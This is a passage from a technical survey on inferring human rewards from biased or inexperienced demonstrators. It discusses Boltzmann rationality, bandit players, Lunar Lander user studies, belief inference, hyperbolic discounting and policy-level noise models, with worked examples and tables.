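where p(a) is the observed frequency. This determines the rewards up to an added constant, and the learner must know β. Its error has two sources, the limited number of choices and the person's own early errors. If the person's total error grows like √T, the average error of the inferred rewards shrinks roughly like 1/√T. The bound becomes loose when the person rarely takes some action, because the learner then has little evidence about it.

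For example, suppose an unbiased person with β = 1 is still learning how good the far reward is, and underestimates x by 3/√t after t choices. After 100 choices, the person believes x is 2.7, but the learner infers 2.4 because its frequencies still include the early mistakes. After 10,000 choices, the learner infers 2.9. The theorems cover only demonstrators who eventually learn the true rewards, and the paper reports no experiments.

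In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead try to recover what the person believes at each moment. They study a person choosing among slot machines (a bandit problem). The true payouts are hard to infer from a good player, who soon stops using the bad machines. Earlier work gives a lower bound on the inference error that shrinks only as 1/√(log T) after T plays by such a player, so halving the bound takes T⁴ plays, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

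Petriconi and colleagues assume that the player chooses machine a with a probability of about

q(a) = v( (μ(a) − κ) / σ(a) ),

where μ(a) is the player's estimate of the machine's payout and σ(a) is the player's uncertainty about it. The function v rises from 0 to 1, and the number κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This closely resembles Thompson sampling, a standard strategy that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best. The uncertainty depends only on how often the player has tried each machine, so a learner who knows the player's initial uncertainty and the randomness of the payouts can calculate it. Inverting v then gives the believed difference between the favourite machine, b, and any other:

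μ(b) − μ(a) = σ(b) v⁻¹(q(b)) − σ(a) v⁻¹(q(a)).

This works only while the player is still exploring. For two machines with σ = 0.5, and with v as the cumulative normal distribution, a 70–30 split of plays implies a believed difference of 0.52. An error of one percentage point in the split changes that difference by about 0.03, but at 99–1 the same error changes it by 0.27. Petriconi and colleagues therefore ignore choices that the player makes too rarely.

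A single choice also gives little information about the probabilities behind it. In one experiment, the player kept the same probabilities for batches of 500 to 2,000 plays so the learner could estimate them from frequencies. In another, with four machines and 2,000 plays, the learner received the exact probabilities of players who used Thompson sampling and two other strategies. The error in the believed differences stayed bounded even though these strategies did not follow the assumed formula exactly. All the players were simulated and updated their beliefs without bias.

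### What each method has to be told

| Method | Information beyond the behaviour | Kinds of error in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| β for each kind of feedback | choices made for known rewards | noise, myopia, peak rewards, optimism |
| β for each label | a judge that recognises biased answers | cognitive biases in constructed labels |
| β for each feature | the relevant features, and attention to them on request | neglected features |
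| IRLEED | who gave each demonstration | noise, individual reward errors, mixed Atari data |
| Feasible sets | a limit on each demonstrator's loss, and a worse baseline | missing knowledge |
| Boltzmann demonstrator who is learning | β, and that the person will learn the true rewards | none (theory only) |
| Bandit player | the approximate choice rule, initial uncertainty and randomness of payouts | inexperience |

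In the table, only Ghosal and colleagues tested planning biases such as myopia. Fitting β made their learner more cautious but did not correct the bias. The cognitive biases in the labels were also systematic, but they affected judgements of single answers, not plans over time. The other experiments involved noise, inattention, inexperience or gaps in knowledge.

When a method recovered the right answer from mostly wrong evidence, it relied on a minority of the evidence that was correct. One preference label in four was correct, and one person in 20 used each portal. A group of equally myopic people has no such minority, so among these methods, only those given known rewards or an outside judgement, such as a ranking, could reveal the group's bias.

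## Tests with real people

Calculating the share of optimal value requires the demonstrator's true reward, which can't be observed directly in a real person. Someone who takes the far option 44% of the time may be myopic with x = 3 or unbiased with x = 0.93. A learner that infers x = 0.93 gets 41% of the optimal value in the first case and 100% in the second, and there is no way to tell from the person's choices which score is right.

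One way researchers have worked around this is to assign participants a goal, usually in a game that keeps score, and check whether the learner recovers it. This works only if the participants pursue that goal. Another way is to compare the learner's conclusions with those of human judges who saw the same behaviour, which measures whether the two agree but not whether either is correct.

Researchers can also test how well a model predicts unseen behaviour. This test doesn't require giving people a goal, so it suits records of everyday life, such as the 110 million trips in the Google Maps application that Rawat and Rust describe. But Shah and colleagues showed in gridworlds that a model can predict behaviour well even when the reward it infers is useless.

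### Ten people play Lunar Lander

After their simulations, Hong and colleagues tested the learner on human play. They simplified the controls of Lunar Lander so that people could manage them, and recorded games by 10 people from their own research community at Berkeley. As in the simulations, the learner had to infer the landing pad's horizontal position. The players generally failed to allow for gravity, and when the pad was off to one side, they tended to crash before moving far enough sideways.

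Hong and colleagues pooled the games, fitted one policy to them by behaviour cloning, and treated this clone as the human demonstrator. The learner's model of the human acted like the clone with probability α and like a near-optimal player otherwise. Raising α from 0 to 1 simulates gradual improvement in researchers' models of people.

As α rose, the model diverged less from the clone, and the error in the inferred position fell. A nearly correct model never led to a badly wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern when they kept the model near-optimal and moved the demonstrator towards the clone instead.

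The fall in divergence was mathematically certain. A mixture gives every action at least α times the clone's probability, so the divergence can be at most log(1/α), which is 0.69 at α = 0.5 and 0.11 at α = 0.9, whatever the people did. The model is also exactly right at α = 1. The informative result is the smooth fall in the position error between these extremes, which Hong and colleagues' stability theorem would predict, rather than a jump like the one in their adversarial example. A real attempt to model people might not improve so directly, because its builders can't mix in the correct model.

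Cloning a group of players also averages over them. Suppose half the players are unbiased and half are myopic, all with x = 3 and β = 1. The unbiased players take the far option 81% of the time and the myopic players 44%, so a clone of the group takes it 62% of the time. A learner that assumes no myopia infers from the clone that x is 1.85, and takes the far option. From a myopic player alone, it would infer 0.93 and take the near option. A test on the clone would miss this error, which affects half the group.

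### What players believe about the game

The players in Hong and colleagues' study misjudged gravity. An earlier paper, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), tried to infer mistakes of this kind by assuming that a person plans well but has false beliefs about what their actions do. For example, someone who hits a tennis ball into the net may have chosen a stroke that would have worked if the ball had moved as they expected.

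The method first observes the person on tasks with known rewards. It looks for believed transition probabilities T, shared by all the tasks, and a soft Q-function for each task that together minimise

−Σ log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)²,

where

δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ].

The first sum rewards values that make the person's actions probable. The second penalises values that violate the soft Bellman equation under the believed probabilities, and ρ sets the size of the penalty. Once the method has estimated T, a learner can use it instead of the real transition probabilities to infer an unknown reward.

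One task is not enough to infer what a person believes their actions do. If the person has only tried to reach one target, anything they do can be explained by assuming they believe every action leads straight to it. Using several targets rules out this explanation, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behaviour for every target.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* reports a user study in which 12 people played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. According to the appendix, each practised for 9 to 18 episodes, then played 45 alone and 45 with assistance, in an order that varied between participants. The game physics that best explained their unassisted play ran more slowly than the real game and had weaker forces, which fits the players' tendency to underestimate gravity.

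When a player pressed a key, the system used these inferred beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then carried out whichever action would come closest to that in the real game. Players landed significantly more often with assistance and crashed significantly less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the system carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

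Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only in simulation, not with these players. They used a 7 × 7 grid where the demonstrator was wrong about which button moved in which direction. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to learn the reward when it assumed the demonstrator knew what the buttons did, but succeeded when it used the beliefs the new method had estimated. Estimating the beliefs and the reward together did better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first from known rewards.

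The improvement in play is also indirect evidence about what people believed. The assisted craft moved 30% more slowly on average, which might help any beginner, and the study had no condition that only slowed the craft down. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much thought. A learner may not need to distinguish false beliefs from simplified planning to infer where someone wants to land, but it would need to do so to predict how that person would play with more time to think.

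The method also assumes that people's beliefs stay the same while the learner observes them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several studies of suboptimal humans share this assumption. People new to a game are likely to violate it, and Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions because players improve with practice.

### Would other people draw the same conclusion?

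Some human errors, such as giving in to temptation, come from bias rather than a lack of skill. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) compared a learner's conclusions about such behaviour with those of human judges.

Their learner describes a person by their preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, level of random noise, degree of hyperbolic discounting, and whether they are naive or sophisticated about their own future choices. It computes a posterior probability for every combination of these traits. Restaurants have an immediate and a delayed payoff, so a nearby donut can tempt even someone who would rather have eaten at the vegetarian cafe.

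In one scenario, a person walking towards a cafe passes a donut shop and goes in. This route makes little sense for someone who wanted a donut all along, since the same shop had a nearer branch. The learner infers that the person either chooses very noisily or is naive. If the person is naive, they prefer the cafe, but not strongly enough to resist the donut.

Evans and colleagues showed such scenarios to people in three experiments:

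- In the first, 120 people rated explanations after seeing evidence that the walker liked the cafe best. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation or, for a walker who took a detour around the shop, to avoiding it.
- In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without that evidence. They most often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that the nearer shop was open, and preferences, such as liking one branch more. Temptation came third. The learner ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.
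- In the third, 50 people saw someone choose the donut shop twice and the cafe once, and judged which the person preferred. The cafe was the answer of 54%, and the learner gave it a probability of 59%. A learner without hyperbolic discounting concluded that the person preferred donuts.

The last result is weaker than it looks. If each of the 50 people gave one answer, 54% means 27 against 23. Evans and colleagues report a 95% interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, but that is the standard error for a sample of this size, and the 95% interval would be about 14 points either way. The data therefore fit an even split or a modest majority for donuts. The two percentages also measure different things, since 50 judges who each thought the cafe 59% likely and answered with their best guess would all have chosen it.

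Nobody can check the judges' answers, because the walker was fictional and had no real preferences to check them against. Agreement between the learner and the judges shows that the learner uses assumptions that people find natural. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a learner needs such assumptions. Human judgement is a reasonable source of them, but the judges' assumptions may be wrong about real people. Evans and colleagues list an alternative to human judgement as a priority for later work.

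### People who repeat their mistakes

Evans and colleagues also warn against relying on prediction. A model may predict perfectly that someone will smoke every day, yet fail to infer that the person wants to quit. Still, a model that predicts people badly is a doubtful basis for inferring what they want, and Boltzmann rationality has an obvious weakness as a predictor because it treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. If someone walks to work by a longer route four days in a row, the model still predicts the shortest route on the fifth.

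In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single actions or trajectories:

P(π) ∝ exp(β V(π))

A person draws one policy and keeps to it, and better policies are more likely to be drawn. After seeing some actions, the learner raises the probability of the policies that fit them and predicts the next action by averaging over all policies. The formula also needs a starting weight for each policy, and Laidlaw and Dragan give more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state, because people tend to be consistent.

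The table shows the predicted probability that a person's next choice is the far option after a run of near choices. The predictions assume that the learner knows x = 3 and β = 1, and they use the degree of consistency that Laidlaw and Dragan chose for most of their experiments.

| Near choices so far | Boltzmann rationality | Policy distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 73% |
| 1 | 81% | 24% |
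| 4 | 81% | 6% |

Large tasks have too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that turns random numbers into a policy, and reward it for producing policies that are good and varied. They then generate games from 50,000 of these policies and train a second network to predict the next action from the game so far.

The predictions were tested on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. The games lasted about three minutes each and used three kitchen layouts. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people's games, although it had learned nothing from human play before each game began.

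Most of the recorded actions, however, were "stay", in which the player did nothing. A model can score well just by predicting this, and a version of the method with no information about the reward did almost as well as the full one. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, that version did poorly. Boltzmann rationality improved, so it had failed partly because it didn't predict pauses. The policy distribution still predicted better than either.

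### Habits as evidence about the reward

The Overcooked experiments used a known reward. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that their model should also improve reward inference, and argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot infer the correct reward. That argument is too strong, because in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, exact planning predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions badly but still inferred rewards that were almost as useful as the true ones.

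The running example suggests that the policy distribution could help when a person repeats the same mistake. After a myopic person chose the near option ten times, the Bayesian learner deciding between x = 1 and x = 3 had almost ruled out the true value, 3. With the policy distribution in place of Boltzmann rationality, the probability of 3 falls only from 50% to 28%, because the learner treats the repetitions as one habit. The probability never goes below 27%, however often the person repeats the choice. After the ten choices, the learner's average estimate of x is 1.56, so it correctly takes the far option.

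The same learner would still fail if the myopic person faced ten separate decisions, each in a different state but with the same x. Under the formula, mistakes in decisions that do not affect one another are independent, so ten near choices reduce the probability of x = 3 to about 0.1%, and the learner takes the near option. The policy distribution can represent a person who keeps making one mistake, but not a tendency, such as impatience, that affects many unrelated decisions.

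### Human and synthetic demonstrations

Simulated demonstrators rarely hesitate unless someone programs them to. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) measured how much such differences between simulated and human demonstrators affect methods that train a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator's. They trained over 500,000 agents with different settings on ten tasks. For the two tasks involving a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from both a person and a trained agent.

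| Task | Random policy | Human demonstrations | Trained agent's demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | −56 | 796 | 2,882 |
| Hammer a nail | −274 | 3,071 | 12,794 |

The human demonstrations score 0.29 on the door task and 0.26 on the hammer task, on a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the trained agent scores 1.

The settings that worked best also depended on who gave the demonstrations. With the trained agent's demonstrations, the best reward was the one from adversarial IRL, log D − log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the demonstrator. With human demonstrations, −log(1 − D) did better. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the adversarial IRL reward sets no limit on the penalty for visiting states that the demonstrator never visits, and the learner could not match the human's timing exactly.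 Showing the discriminator the demonstrator's actions as well as the states helped on most tasks with synthetic demonstrations but made results worse with human ones.

The experiments covered only two tasks and scored the learner's policy, not its reward, but they still give a reason for caution about rankings of IRL methods based on simulated demonstrators. Beliaev and Pedarsani's Atari tests also support this caution, since every method scored badly when it learned only from human recordings.

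### An assigned score is not always the person's goal

Lack of skill does not fully explain the low human scores on the door task. The task gives the highest reward when the door is fully open, but people decided for themselves when they had finished, and some may have stopped a little earlier because they considered the door open. An evaluator who takes the score as the true reward counts stopping early as a mistake, but a learner that inferred "open the door far enough" might be closer to the person's goal than the score is. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and still consider the score a reasonable measure of the trained policies.

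Such gaps are probably small in a game with one clear objective, and larger where people care about several things, such as speed, comfort and not looking foolish. Fitting each participant separately can reduce them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) did this with ratings instead of demonstrations. Each person spent about an hour in the study and rated clips of behaviour in a simulated environment. The researchers trained a reward function on that person's ratings alone, then used it to train an agent. They repeated both steps five times to account for randomness in training. This method avoids averaging over people, but it relies on the ratings reflecting what the person wants.

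Assigning a goal also limits which biases an experiment can examine. Assigned goals work well for studying errors of skill and belief, such as misjudging gravity, because a person can sincerely try to land on a pad and fail. But temptation and procrastination arise when a person's own wants conflict, and telling them to pursue a single score removes most of that conflict. Of the experiments described here, only those by Evans and colleagues dealt with temptation, and they involved an imaginary person giving in to it.
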